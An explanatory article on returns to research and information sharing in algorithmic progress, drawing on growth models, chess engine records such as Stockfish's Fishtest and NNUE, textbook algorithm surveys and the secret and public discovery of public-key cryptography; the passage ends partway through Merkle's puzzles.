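# How the number of researchers and the sharing of information affect progress on algorithmic problems

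## How researchers and shared information enter the rate of progress

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. An algorithmic problem is a task stated exactly enough that people can check whether a procedure solves it, or how well. Examples include sorting a list, finding the prime factors of a large number, choosing a good chess move in a fixed time, and training a language model to a set level of accuracy. Algorithmic progress happens when people find procedures that get the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. Faster chips also bring gains, so anyone measuring algorithmic progress has to separate the two.

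How researchers measure progress depends on the problem. When an answer is either right or wrong, they can measure the program's running time or the cost of the computation. When answers can be better or worse, they use a score, such as the Elo ratings of chess programs, which are calculated from game results. For factoring, the usual record is the size of the largest number that anyone has factored. These measures don't convert neatly into one another. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) address this by estimating how much less computation a new program needs to match an old one. They call this software efficiency and track it from 2013 to 2024 for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. The conversion loses information, because a new method may save far more computation on large problems than on small ones,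 and a narrow benchmark can become easy while scores on a broad one hardly change.

Around 2013, people trying to forecast AI became interested in how fast software efficiency rises when more people work on a problem, and how much this depends on whether they can see one another's results. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know whether AI systems that improved AI would set off an intelligence explosion, with progress feeding on itself. People on every side of that dispute already cited Moore's law and the record of chess programs, but interpreted them differently. In the paper that MIRI announced in *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that each side express its view as a curve of returns on investment and say which curves history had already ruled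 out. MIRI then published Katja Grace's survey of six kinds of software, for which the data were collected to address the same question, according to the release note, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*.

### The growth model

Economists already had a suitable model, built for whole economies. In Paul Romer's version of 1990, a country that doubled its research effort would double its growth rate and keep it doubled. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the records of industrialised economies contradict this, since research effort had risen and growth had not sped up to match. He changed Romer's model to fit. Other researchers have since applied the Jones version to single technologies such as chips, crops, medicines and software. For an algorithm it reads:

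growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the algorithm, for instance its software efficiency. Its growth rate is proportional, so 0.1 means 10% a year. R is research effort, measured as the number of researchers at work in a period, their hours, or the money spent on them. The constant θ sets the scale and differs between fields. The parallelisation exponent λ determines how the speed of progress responds to more researchers working at once. The difficulty exponent β determines how much harder each further proportional improvement becomes as the algorithm gets better. Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that ideas never get harder to find.

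The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Everywhere they looked, effort was rising substantially while research productivity, the proportional gain per researcher, was falling sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

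Clancy's review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found broad agreement that constant effort does not produce constant proportional gains, but disagreement over whether proportional gains are the right measure. Between 1980 and 2008, for example, American agricultural research stayed roughly level while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That is growth of 1.5% on a yield of 100 bushels but only 1% on a yield of 150. Bloom and colleagues would call this ideas getting harder to find, while their critics see the same effort producing the same 1.5 bushels. Both descriptions fit the model when β = 1, since a constant R then produces a steady absolute gain. For algorithms the proportional view seems more natural, because a program that needs a tenth of the computation lets its owner do ten times as much on the same machines, whatever the starting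 point.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort, R, by dividing research spending by the wages of scientists. This gives the number of scientists the money could have hired, so R includes equipment as well as people. This matters in fields such as AI, where experiments take up a large part of the budget.

The ratio of the exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. When effort and quality both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort. (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a rate of return from cumulative effort, meaning all the research done so far, which is equivalent in steady growth.) For chips, research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while density doubled every two years for forty-odd years, or about twenty doublings. So r for chips is somewhere around 5, even though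 the productivity of each researcher collapsed. Ideas can get much harder to find while the returns to research are still high. In the simplest models of an intelligence explosion, such as the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, feedback from AI researchers exceeds diminishing returns only when r is above 1.

Many economists write the model for the absolute yearly gain in A and put an exponent φ on A, which makes β equal to 1 minus φ. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses φ for β itself. From here on, λ, β and r keep the meanings above, even where a source uses different letters.

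### More researchers now, harder ideas later

If the number of researchers in a field suddenly grows tenfold, the speed of progress immediately rises by a factor of 10^λ, where λ is the parallelisation exponent.

| λ | Speed with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 22 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 316 times |

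λ could fall below 1 because researchers can duplicate each other's work. A second factory that copies the first can double the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of a result serves everybody (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be split into different useful tasks, done at the same time, and fitted back together. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

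Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, goes further and objects to a constant λ, which implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. Even at a λ of 0.4, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 250 times as fast. But engineers who want a factory to make robots faster must find an improvement, install it and test it, often over several rounds, and no number of extra engineers can double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell concludes that today's tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work limit how much effort a field can use, and that better tools raise the limit. This is hard to deny for very large increases in the number of researchers, but a constant λ may still be a fair approximation for a field that grows from ten people to a hundred.

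If the number of researchers stays fixed, the algorithm keeps improving, but each doubling of its quality takes 2^β times as long as the one before, where β is the difficulty exponent. If the first doubling takes two years, the next two take four and eight years when β is 1, or about 2.8 and four years when β is 0.5. Keeping the doubling time constant requires adding researchers, and the number needed depends on r. Each doubling of quality requires twice as many researchers when r is 1, and four times as many when r is 0.5.

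Most fields add researchers over time, which makes the two exponents very hard to tell apart. If research effort and the efficiency of an algorithm have both grown by 10% a year for decades, then r is 1. This history fits both perfect parallelisation on a problem that gets harder quickly (λ and β both 1) and poor parallelisation on a problem that gets harder slowly (λ and β both 0.4). If the number of researchers then jumps tenfold and keeps growing by 10% a year, the algorithm's growth rate rises immediately to 100% a year with both exponents at 1, and to 25% with both at 0.4. Ten years later, the algorithm is 6.7 times as good as it would have been without the extra researchers in the first case, and 2.7 times as good in the second. In the very long run it is ten times as good in both cases, but forecasts for the first few years depend on the values of the exponents.

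A common workaround is to assume one exponent and compute the other. *GATE* takes an r of about 1.25 for software from earlier estimates, assumes a λ of 0.4, and divides λ by r to get a β of 0.32. With a λ of 1, the same r would give a β of 0.8.

The model is hard to fit to real data. Erdil and colleagues note that fitting it takes at least four measurements of A even without noise, and that in practice it often fits no better with a measure of research effort than with λ set to zero, as if researchers made no difference. They attribute much of this to the measures of effort. For a chess engine, R could count only the few people who write the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because generators,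 fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they could not build a single series for the research behind them.

Knowledge from outside causes a similar problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that counts of an AI company's own staff and computers leave out the academic research the company draws on. Cleaner evidence has to come from sudden changes in the number of researchers, or from experiments that set the number. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents (AI models that work through a task over many steps) the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period.

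### What sharing changes

The growth model has no term for information sharing, so sharing can affect progress only through the quantities already in the model. It can raise or lower λ by changing how much work is duplicated, and it can make the true R larger than the counted R through spillover from one group to another.

Sharing information can speed up progress because one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of public-key cryptography, which any number of people can use to encrypt messages at the same time. Even if one group worked hard to find a result, the next group needs to do little more than understand it. When researchers can see each other's results, they can skip work that others have done and improve on someone else's best attempt. If failures are also recorded, they can avoid dead ends.

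Under final disclosure, researchers share work only when it is complete. Under intermediate disclosure, they share unfinished work while the problem is still open, so one person can finish another's partial solution months before the problem would otherwise be solved.

Sharing also takes time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone on a programming project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people make n(n−1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair needs to talk for half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of ten, each member loses four and a half hours. The team gets the most done at about forty members, when talking takes almost half of everyone's week, and at 81 members it takes the whole week. Real teams reduce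 this time by splitting into parts or by writing things down once for everyone to read, though the reading also adds up. Trammell expects AI systems to coordinate more easily than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can pass code and experiment logs to each other without years of training.

Those identical starting points also create a risk that everyone tries the same thing. If ten groups try different methods, each with an independent 10% chance of working, at least one group succeeds 65% of the time. If a promising early result draws all ten to one method, the chance is 10%. The groups would then have done better not knowing about each other's work, at least at the start. Trammell makes the same point about copies of an AI model, which share its biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one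 Bohr.

Finally, openness will lead some people to hold back their work or do less of it. A company that publishes a better algorithm lets rivals use it without having funded the research, and a contestant who posts a half-finished solution may lose the prize to someone who finishes it. Secrecy protects the reward, but rivals secretly working toward the same prize are likely to repeat one another's experiments, and each of those experiments will count as research effort in R.

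## Chess engines, solvers and other software with long records

A few kinds of software have performance records going back decades. Chess programs have rating lists, logic solvers have regular contests, and mathematicians keep a list of the largest numbers that anyone has factored. These records contain a good deal of data on how fast the algorithms improved but very little on how much work that took. Because they cover only half of the growth model, it is hard to estimate the exponents λ and β from them, even though they ought to be the best source for doing so.

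### Six fields with no count of the work

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records of this kind for six fields, counting chess and Go as one.

| Field | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | Time to solve the same problems in successive contests | 5–15% less time each year |
| Chess | Elo rating of the best programs | About 50 points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware |
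| Go | Strength in handicap stones | About one stone a year over three decades, roughly half of it from hardware |
| Physics simulation | Effective computing speed | Software and hardware contributed about equally |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year, hardware share unclear |
| Mixed integer programming (planning problems with whole-number choices) | Time to solve a fixed set of problems | Speed roughly doubled each year |
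| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy on speech, language and vision tasks | Steeply diminishing gains, with recent jumps in vision |

Between 2007 and 2011, SAT solvers improved more on hard problems than on easy ones. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The contest organisers publish the time that every entrant took on every problem, and Grace found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests during this period. For each one she divided the best later time by the best earlier time. The average was 0.65 over two years, or 19% less time per year. Solving time fell by 9% a year for problems that had first taken under a second, and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. For randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% a year for the easier ones and 29% for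 the harder ones. Her summary figure of 5–15% looks low compared with these results.

Chess ratings rise with faster computers as well as with better programs. One way to separate these effects is to run old and new programs on the same machine. Grace found that the 2006 version of Rybka, the best engine of its day, was rated about 200 Elo points below a later version on equal hardware. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%.) Another way is to run the same programs on a faster machine. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association did this in 2008, the average program gained 120 points. Grace called these estimates very noisy, but consistent with hardware having supplied about half of the long-run gain.

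She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware to progress across the six fields. The comparison is multiplicative, so if faster chips made programs 100 times as fast over some period, better algorithms made them a further 10 to 100 times as fast. The estimate reappears in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), labeled "low confidence", with a note that the group had not recently examined the topic carefully.

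The low confidence seems right, partly because people tend to write about the algorithms that improved most. The physics data came from a 2004 report that argued for more large-scale simulation. In its most striking example, algorithms are credited with a ten-million-fold speedup in simulating magnetic spins between 1970 and 1995, compared with a thousandfold from hardware. Mixed integer programming likewise drew attention because its solvers had sped up so much. Grace put more trust in contests and in problems chosen before the progress happened. For factoring, she didn't estimate how much progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware, since the computing time behind each record had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990.

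Grace had also hoped to learn how progress depends on the number of people in a field and how much they share, but the data did not allow it. A chess program may belong to one person, but nobody knows how many hours that person spends on it or how many of its ideas came from other programmers. Grace therefore assumed that effort in a field stays roughly constant over a few years. This assumption helps to explain sudden jumps by ruling out changes in effort as their cause, but it can't be used to estimate λ or r. One of the few input series in her survey is the US Defense Department's spending on biometrics, which rose from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011, but it covers only one sponsor of one branch of computer vision.

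### The spread among textbook algorithms

Six fields, several of them famous for fast progress, are a poor sample of algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson used a much wider sample in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*. They searched 57 textbooks for problems the textbook writers considered important, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network, and then traced the algorithms for each problem through more than 1,100 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input.

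The number of steps a better algorithm saves depends on the size of the problem. A simple sorting method takes about n² steps for n items and a good one about n log n. For a thousand items the good method needs about 100 times fewer steps, and for a million items about 50,000 times fewer. In a draft covering 128 problems, or "algorithm families", Sherry and Thompson therefore found that the share on which algorithms had improved faster than hardware was 17% for inputs of a thousand items, 30% for a million and 45% for a billion. The median family improved by 6% a year for a thousand items and by 28% for a billion.

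Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large inputs, while 13% improved by more than 1,000% a year because a method whose running time grew exponentially was replaced with one whose running time grew far more slowly. The version published in 2021 covers 113 families and has very similar results. According to MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, 43% of families improved at least as fast as Moore's law on large problems, and 14% improved far faster.

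These gains came in large, rare steps, whereas Grace found fairly smooth curves. This is probably because a chess engine contains hundreds of small methods and settings that programmers can improve one at a time, while a textbook family has had six to eight algorithms in its history.

Sherry and Thompson had no data on effort either. A family that never improved may have attracted no researchers, or its first algorithm may already have been the best possible. They also found that the share of families improved in each decade fell after the 1970s, when it was 30%. Perhaps the easy discoveries had run out, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out. In the growth model, the first explanation means a high β and the second a smaller R, and they have opposite implications for the effect of adding many more researchers.

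### Open code and open testing in chess

Among these records, only Stockfish's covers its developers' work as well as their results. The engine first appeared in 2008 and was derived from the open-source program Glaurung. By then, open code already had a reputation for speeding up computer chess. Fruit, whose code was public until 2005, had influenced many later programs. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini topped the ratings in 2013, told an interviewer that he took many techniques from the open engine IPPOLIT and the design of his multi-processor code from Stockfish. He said that twenty years earlier, a programmer had to invent every part from scratch.

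Grace looked for this effect in the ratings and did not find it. Ratings had climbed steadily for decades, jumped in 2008 when Rybka 3 was released, and then stayed flat while the open engines spread.

The year she was writing, Stockfish's developers also opened up their testing. Until then one developer, Marco Costalba, had run the test games himself, which held everyone up. Gary Linscott built Fishtest, which spreads the games over volunteers' computers. A developer submits a patch, a small change to the code. According to Fishtest's documentation, each volunteer's machine downloads the current engine and the patched one, compiles both, plays them against each other and uploads the results. The server stops the test once the results are statistically decisive. In the early design, a patch played up to 16,000 fast games and, if it passed, up to 60,000 slower ones.

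Fishtest plays so many games that it can detect gains too small for a programmer to see by watching games. The developers' data, reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), imply that a patch equivalent to making the engine 1% faster has nearly an 85% chance of passing the slower test.

Fishtest is also a form of intermediate disclosure. In the forum thread that announced it, *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, Costalba pointed out that most chess engine developers still guarded their work and released only finished programs. Houdart objected that anyone could buy a couple of cheap servers and play 100,000 games a day, and that the hard part was having the ideas. Another programmer asked whether a public list of earlier tests, both successes and failures, might spark ideas, and Linscott said this visibility was a benefit of the system.

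Stockfish's record since then gives the optimists some support. By one estimate it gained about 700 Elo points in roughly eight years on constant hardware, or nearly 90 a year, while Grace's figures imply about 25 a year from software over the earlier decades. But Stockfish's developers measure new versions against old ones, which tends to exaggerate gains, and the engine started behind Houdini, so it could catch up partly by using ideas that were already public. Open testing also brought donated computing power. Fishtest ran on up to six computers in its first weeks, and in 2023 the Stockfish team reported that it could use tens of thousands of processor cores. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from developers seeing each other's failures and how much came from running many more test games.

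### An idea that came from shogi

The largest single step in this history came from programmers working on shogi, or Japanese chess. A chess engine searches ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Until 2020 Stockfish computed that score with a handwritten formula based on chess concepts, which its developers had refined patch by patch on Fishtest. In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced a small neural network to score shogi positions. After a typical move, the program recomputes only part of the network, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Programmers call this kind of network NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network".

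YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), written by the developer of a leading shogi engine, explains that shogi programmers had borrowed Stockfish's search methods for about five years while giving almost nothing back. Stockfish's scoring formula did not suit shogi, so they had developed their own, which ended up better. A shogi programmer known as nodchip added the network to Stockfish in 2019, partly to return the favour, according to the archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*. Chess programmers adopted it in the summer of 2020.

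Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the neural network gained 93 Elo points in a test of 60,000 fast games and 89 in a test of 40,000 slower ones. By the conversion that Erdil and colleagues use, this one patch roughly doubled software efficiency, equivalent to more than a year of Stockfish's average progress.

Spillover of this kind is slow even when everything is public. Nasu's method took two years to reach chess, although Isozaki, who wrote YaneuraOu, had predicted a gain of about 100 points almost a year before the switch. Most of the discussion was in Japanese, and the method reached chess through one programmer who worked on both games. The separation may also have helped the method emerge. Chess programmers were improving their formula a little every week by testing thousands of small changes, so they had no reason to abandon it. The formula was no use in shogi,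 so programmers there had to try something else.

Since then, the Stockfish team has continued to use ideas and data from outside. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open engine with a much larger neural network, supplied billions of training positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In 2024 the Stockfish team removed the handcrafted formula. It trained Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored, and reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, released that January. On one of the main rating lists, the new version has about 3,650 points, the highest of any engine that runs on ordinary processors.

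### From test counts to λ and r

Erdil and colleagues used the Fishtest log to estimate λ and β separately, which long records rarely allow.

For A they used software efficiency, and they converted each rating gap between versions into an equivalent speedup with the formula

speedup = exp(Elo gain / 143)

so that a gain of about 99 points counts as a doubling of speed. This gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. For research effort R, they took the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day.

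In the exact solution of the growth equation, A^β rises between any two dates by an amount proportional to the sum of R^λ over the days in between. If λ is 0.4, for example, a day with 100 tests counts 1.3 times as much as a day with 50. Given trial values of λ and β, one can use the test counts to predict how much the engine should have improved from one version to the next. Real progress is uneven, so Erdil and colleagues added random noise of a type that allows rare large jumps, which they needed to account for the arrival of the neural network in 2020. They then searched for the exponents and noise settings that made the actual record most probable, and repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data to see how much the estimates varied.

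The fit gave estimates of 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08), 0.48 for β (0.07) and 0.83 for r (0.15). The range within two standard errors is about 0.23 to 0.55 for λ and 0.53 to 1.13 for r. The λ of about 0.4 that people quote for software comes from this fit.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, far above the fitted 0.83. This shortcut works only if both series have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's had not. With an r of 0.83 and tests growing by 23% a year, steady growth in efficiency would be about 19% a year. In the fitted model, efficiency grew much faster than that because the project was young and had many easy improvements left, and progress should slow as those run out.

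Later ratings offer a rough check on the model's figure. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists Stockfish versions at several time controls. Between version 12 in September 2020 and version 18 in January 2026, the engine gained 42 points a year in the fastest games and 26 a year at the next slower setting. At Fishtest's exchange rates between speed and Elo, both gains are equivalent to a speedup of about 20% a year. This is very close to the model's figure, though the closeness is probably partly luck. The time controls may not match Fishtest's, and the number of tests may have grown at a different rate since 2024. Strong engines also draw more of their games, which shrinks the rating gaps between them.

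To check whether the number of tests affects Stockfish's progress, Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ is zero, so that Stockfish improves at the same rate however many tests the volunteers run. If the tests had no effect, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with tests. This is evidence that the number of tests matters, but it is modest for eleven years of daily records, and Erdil and colleagues thought that a change in the model's specification could plausibly overturn it.

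### The same method in other fields

For the whole American economy, they had annual productivity and a count of researchers for 1948 to 2014, taken from Bloom and colleagues. For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over a long period and the number of people who had published on the subject. A single data point cannot determine two exponents, so they used a Bayesian method, starting from a very wide range of possible values and keeping those that fitted the data point.

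| Field | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.55) | 0.48 (0.34 to 0.61) | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.13) |
| US productivity | 1.33 (−0.3 to 3.0) | 5.42 (0.4 to 10.4) | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.36) |
| Computer vision | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.0) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.1) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.7) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.9) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.9) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.9) |
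| Linear programming | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.8) | 1.29 (0.25 to 5.0) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.1) |

*The ranges in the first two rows are two standard errors either side, and the r for US productivity assumes that λ is positive. The other ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.*

The λ column is nearly useless outside chess. Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues gave λ a 90% range of 0.08 to 12.7, and the software data narrowed it only a little. The records for the economy cover 67 years, but productivity and the number of researchers rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. By their calculation, the records therefore hold about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. They could not rule out that researchers made no difference to productivity.

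The r column is more informative, but its highest value, 4.2 for SAT solvers, has little evidence behind it. Erdil and colleagues assumed that the solvers' efficiency had doubled every two years from 1997 to 2018. They based this on Moore's law and one sentence in another paper's abstract, which rated progress in algorithms as at least as important as progress in hardware. Grace concluded that SAT solvers took about 10% less time each year, which implies a doubling every six or seven years. Dividing that slower growth by the same growth in researchers gives an r of about 1.3. The two estimates cover different periods, but a gap of this size matters because people use r to forecast an intelligence explosion.

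The rows also don't all measure the same thing. The computer vision figure measures the computation needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the amount of experience a program needs to learn a task. Neither measures the computation needed to run the finished program, which is what matters if AI systems are to do more research on the same chips.

Epoch AI's companion article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the most weight to Stockfish because it had the best data. The article treats Stockfish's r of just under 1 as weak evidence against software progress that accelerates on its own, but considers it very plausible, from all the cases together, that r for software exceeds 1. Work that uses these results has mostly kept the higher estimates. *GATE*, for example, cites them for its r of 1.25, which is well above the chess estimate.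 *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports newer estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges also run from below 1 to above it.

### Old engines on new machines

All of this assumes that an Elo gain has a definite equivalent in computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned a related assumption in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), which divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A modern engine may easily beat a 1995 engine on a modern machine but have a much smaller advantage on a 1995 machine, because its designers built it for hardware that did not exist then.

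Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate improvement at the original task from adaptation to newer hardware. The first half would run the old engine on its own hardware and find how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. The second would run the new engine on current hardware and find how much computation the old engine needs to win. The first result measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on, and the second also includes the gain from adaptation. In his illustration, the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software progress would then be a factor of 100 measured on the old hardware, or 10,000 measured on the new.

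A commenter who had already run part of this experiment estimated that about 70% of the rating gain over 25 years came from algorithms and 30% from computers, give or take ten percentage points. The estimate compared the 700 points Stockfish gained on constant hardware with 375 points from eight years of faster machines. But if computing power grew 400-fold and each doubling added 70 points, as the commenter also wrote, faster machines would have added about 600 points, and the split would be close to even. A fortyfold increase would give 375. An even split would also agree better with Grace.

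The estimate of r also depends on how many Elo points a doubling is worth. Erdil and colleagues assumed 99 at every level of play. In the discussion of Christiano's question, the same commenter put it at around 300 for very weak hardware, 70 in the range where engines normally play and 30 after about ten doublings. Another thought that even 70 was on the high side. If it is 70, each Elo gain represents a larger gain in efficiency than Erdil and colleagues assumed, so β falls from 0.48 to 0.34 and Stockfish's r rises from 0.83 to about 1.17, crossing the threshold of 1. λ and the model's fit do not change.

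None of these measures include the computation used to train the neural network. Christiano wanted to leave out, or at least measure separately, any knowledge that an engine had gained from large computations in advance, because counting it would overstate what human research had achieved. Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions. The efficiency series records only how well the finished program plays in a given time, so it counts gains from training computation as better software. The same issue is larger in Go, where one commenter noted that the open engine KataGo, running on a single processor core without much search, plays at a level that older programs could not reach on a whole cluster. That gain depends on modern hardware to train such networks.

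### What a test count leaves out

The measure of effort, the number of tests, is at least as open to doubt as the measure of progress. It doesn't reliably track the number of people or the hours they work, because a single programmer can submit twenty versions of one idea and the number of tests per day depends on how many volunteers leave their computers running. Smaller improvements also take more games to detect, so the computation per test has probably grown as improvements have shrunk. In that case total computation rose by more than 23% a year, and an r measured against it would be lower. The count also omits shogi programmers and the Leela team, which tends to push r up, since part of what looks like a return on Fishtest's work came from theirs.

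Faster progress could also lead to more testing. Volunteers may donate more computing time when the engine is improving quickly and programmers are excited about it, in which case tests and progress would rise together even if extra tests added little. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes the amount of research for reasons unrelated to progress. Erdil and colleagues could not find anything of that kind for Stockfish, so they regarded the result as weak evidence.

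One commenter replied to Christiano that chess is far from a typical case and would reveal little about AI as a whole. The commenter argued that chess has a long, steady record because it never had one huge breakthrough and instead progressed through many narrow, chess-specific tricks. Sherry and Thompson's survey supports the point about selection, since very few of its algorithm families have a history like that. Another commenter objected that modern engines owe most of their gains to the training of neural networks, so comparing them with older methods would not help to forecast AI. Christiano replied that he still thought the different kinds of software research were related. If doubling the research doubled performance in a few different fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks, and if such returns were rare he would be more sceptical.

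Stockfish developers can reliably test an idea by running thousands of short games on donated machines and judging the result by one number, an advantage that most AI research lacks. A change to the way a large model learns may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it helped. Epoch AI makes a related point in its caveats, that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because faster machines let researchers try more complicated ideas. Nearly all the estimates of r come from periods when computers were getting faster, so they may be too high for a period in which the number of researchers grows and the chips stay the same.

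## Cryptography: secret and public research on the same problems

Most chess programmers could decide whether to share their code, but in cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, governments made that decision for their staff. During the 1970s, intelligence agencies and their industrial partners worked in secret while a few university researchers worked on some of the same problems in public. Papers released years later show when each side made its discoveries. We don't have head-counts for the two sides, so we can't estimate λ or β from these dates, but they do show how long a closed group stayed ahead of an open one. This matters now that AI companies publish less about their methods.

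### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. A network of a thousand people needs about half a million keys, one for each pair, and in the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage their keys. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, he recalled that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication without a shared secret was plainly impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the mixture. The caller needed no secret because the recipient took part in the encryption.

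In January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) extended this to written messages with a proof based on three enormous tables that anyone may see. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient then looks up that entry and k together in the third table to recover the message. If the entries are random enough, an eavesdropper can't work back from x to k. The first table would have around 2^100 entries and the other two about the square of that. Nobody could build tables that large, so GCHQ needed a formula that behaved like them.

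GCHQ took almost four years to find a method for public key cryptography. Clifford Cocks (2008) recalled in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that the agency's chief mathematician had no objection in principle but no idea how to do it, and that several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Cocks joined in 1973 after starting a doctorate in number theory. His mentor described the problem to him one afternoon, and he worked out the basis of a method at home that evening. He said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it had helped not to know how many people had already failed.

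Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, used the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy and recovering them from the product is hard. The recipient keeps the primes secret and announces the product N. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so that N is 33. To send the number 5, the sender raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 26. The recipient uses the two primes to work out that the message leaves the same remainder as 26^7 when divided by 11, which is 5, and the same remainder as 26 when divided by 3, which is 2. Only one number below 33 fits both, and that is 5. With primes a hundred digits long, an eavesdropper would have to factor N, and by Cocks's estimate this took about N^(1/4) steps, or 10^50. (Public mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor.)

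Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, then found two more methods. In the second and simpler one, both parties know a number x and a large modulus, the number they divide by to get remainders. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of x^a, and the other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder of x^b. Each then raises the remainder they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of x^(ab), which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper who has seen only the two remainders they sent has no known quick way to calculate the key.

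### The public rediscovery

Whitfield Diffie, at Stanford University, had the general idea of public-key cryptography in May 1975. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) recalled that he and his colleague Martin Hellman expected a working system to be very hard to find, so they first wrote a paper on what such systems would make possible. They mailed out drafts in December. One reached Peter Blatman, a Berkeley student who knew that another student, Ralph Merkle, had been working on the problem since the autumn of 1974.

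In Merkle's method, one person sends a million puzzles, each hiding a different key, and the other solves one at random. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle was chosen and has to solve half of them on average. In Diffie's example, the legitimate user needs about a minute and the eavesdropper about a year. Merkle's lecturer rejected the idea as a course project, so Merkle dropped the course. In October 1975 a leading computing journal turned down his paper. The referee's report, reproduced in Merkle (1974), *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels*, put the paper outside "the mainstream of present cryptography thinking".

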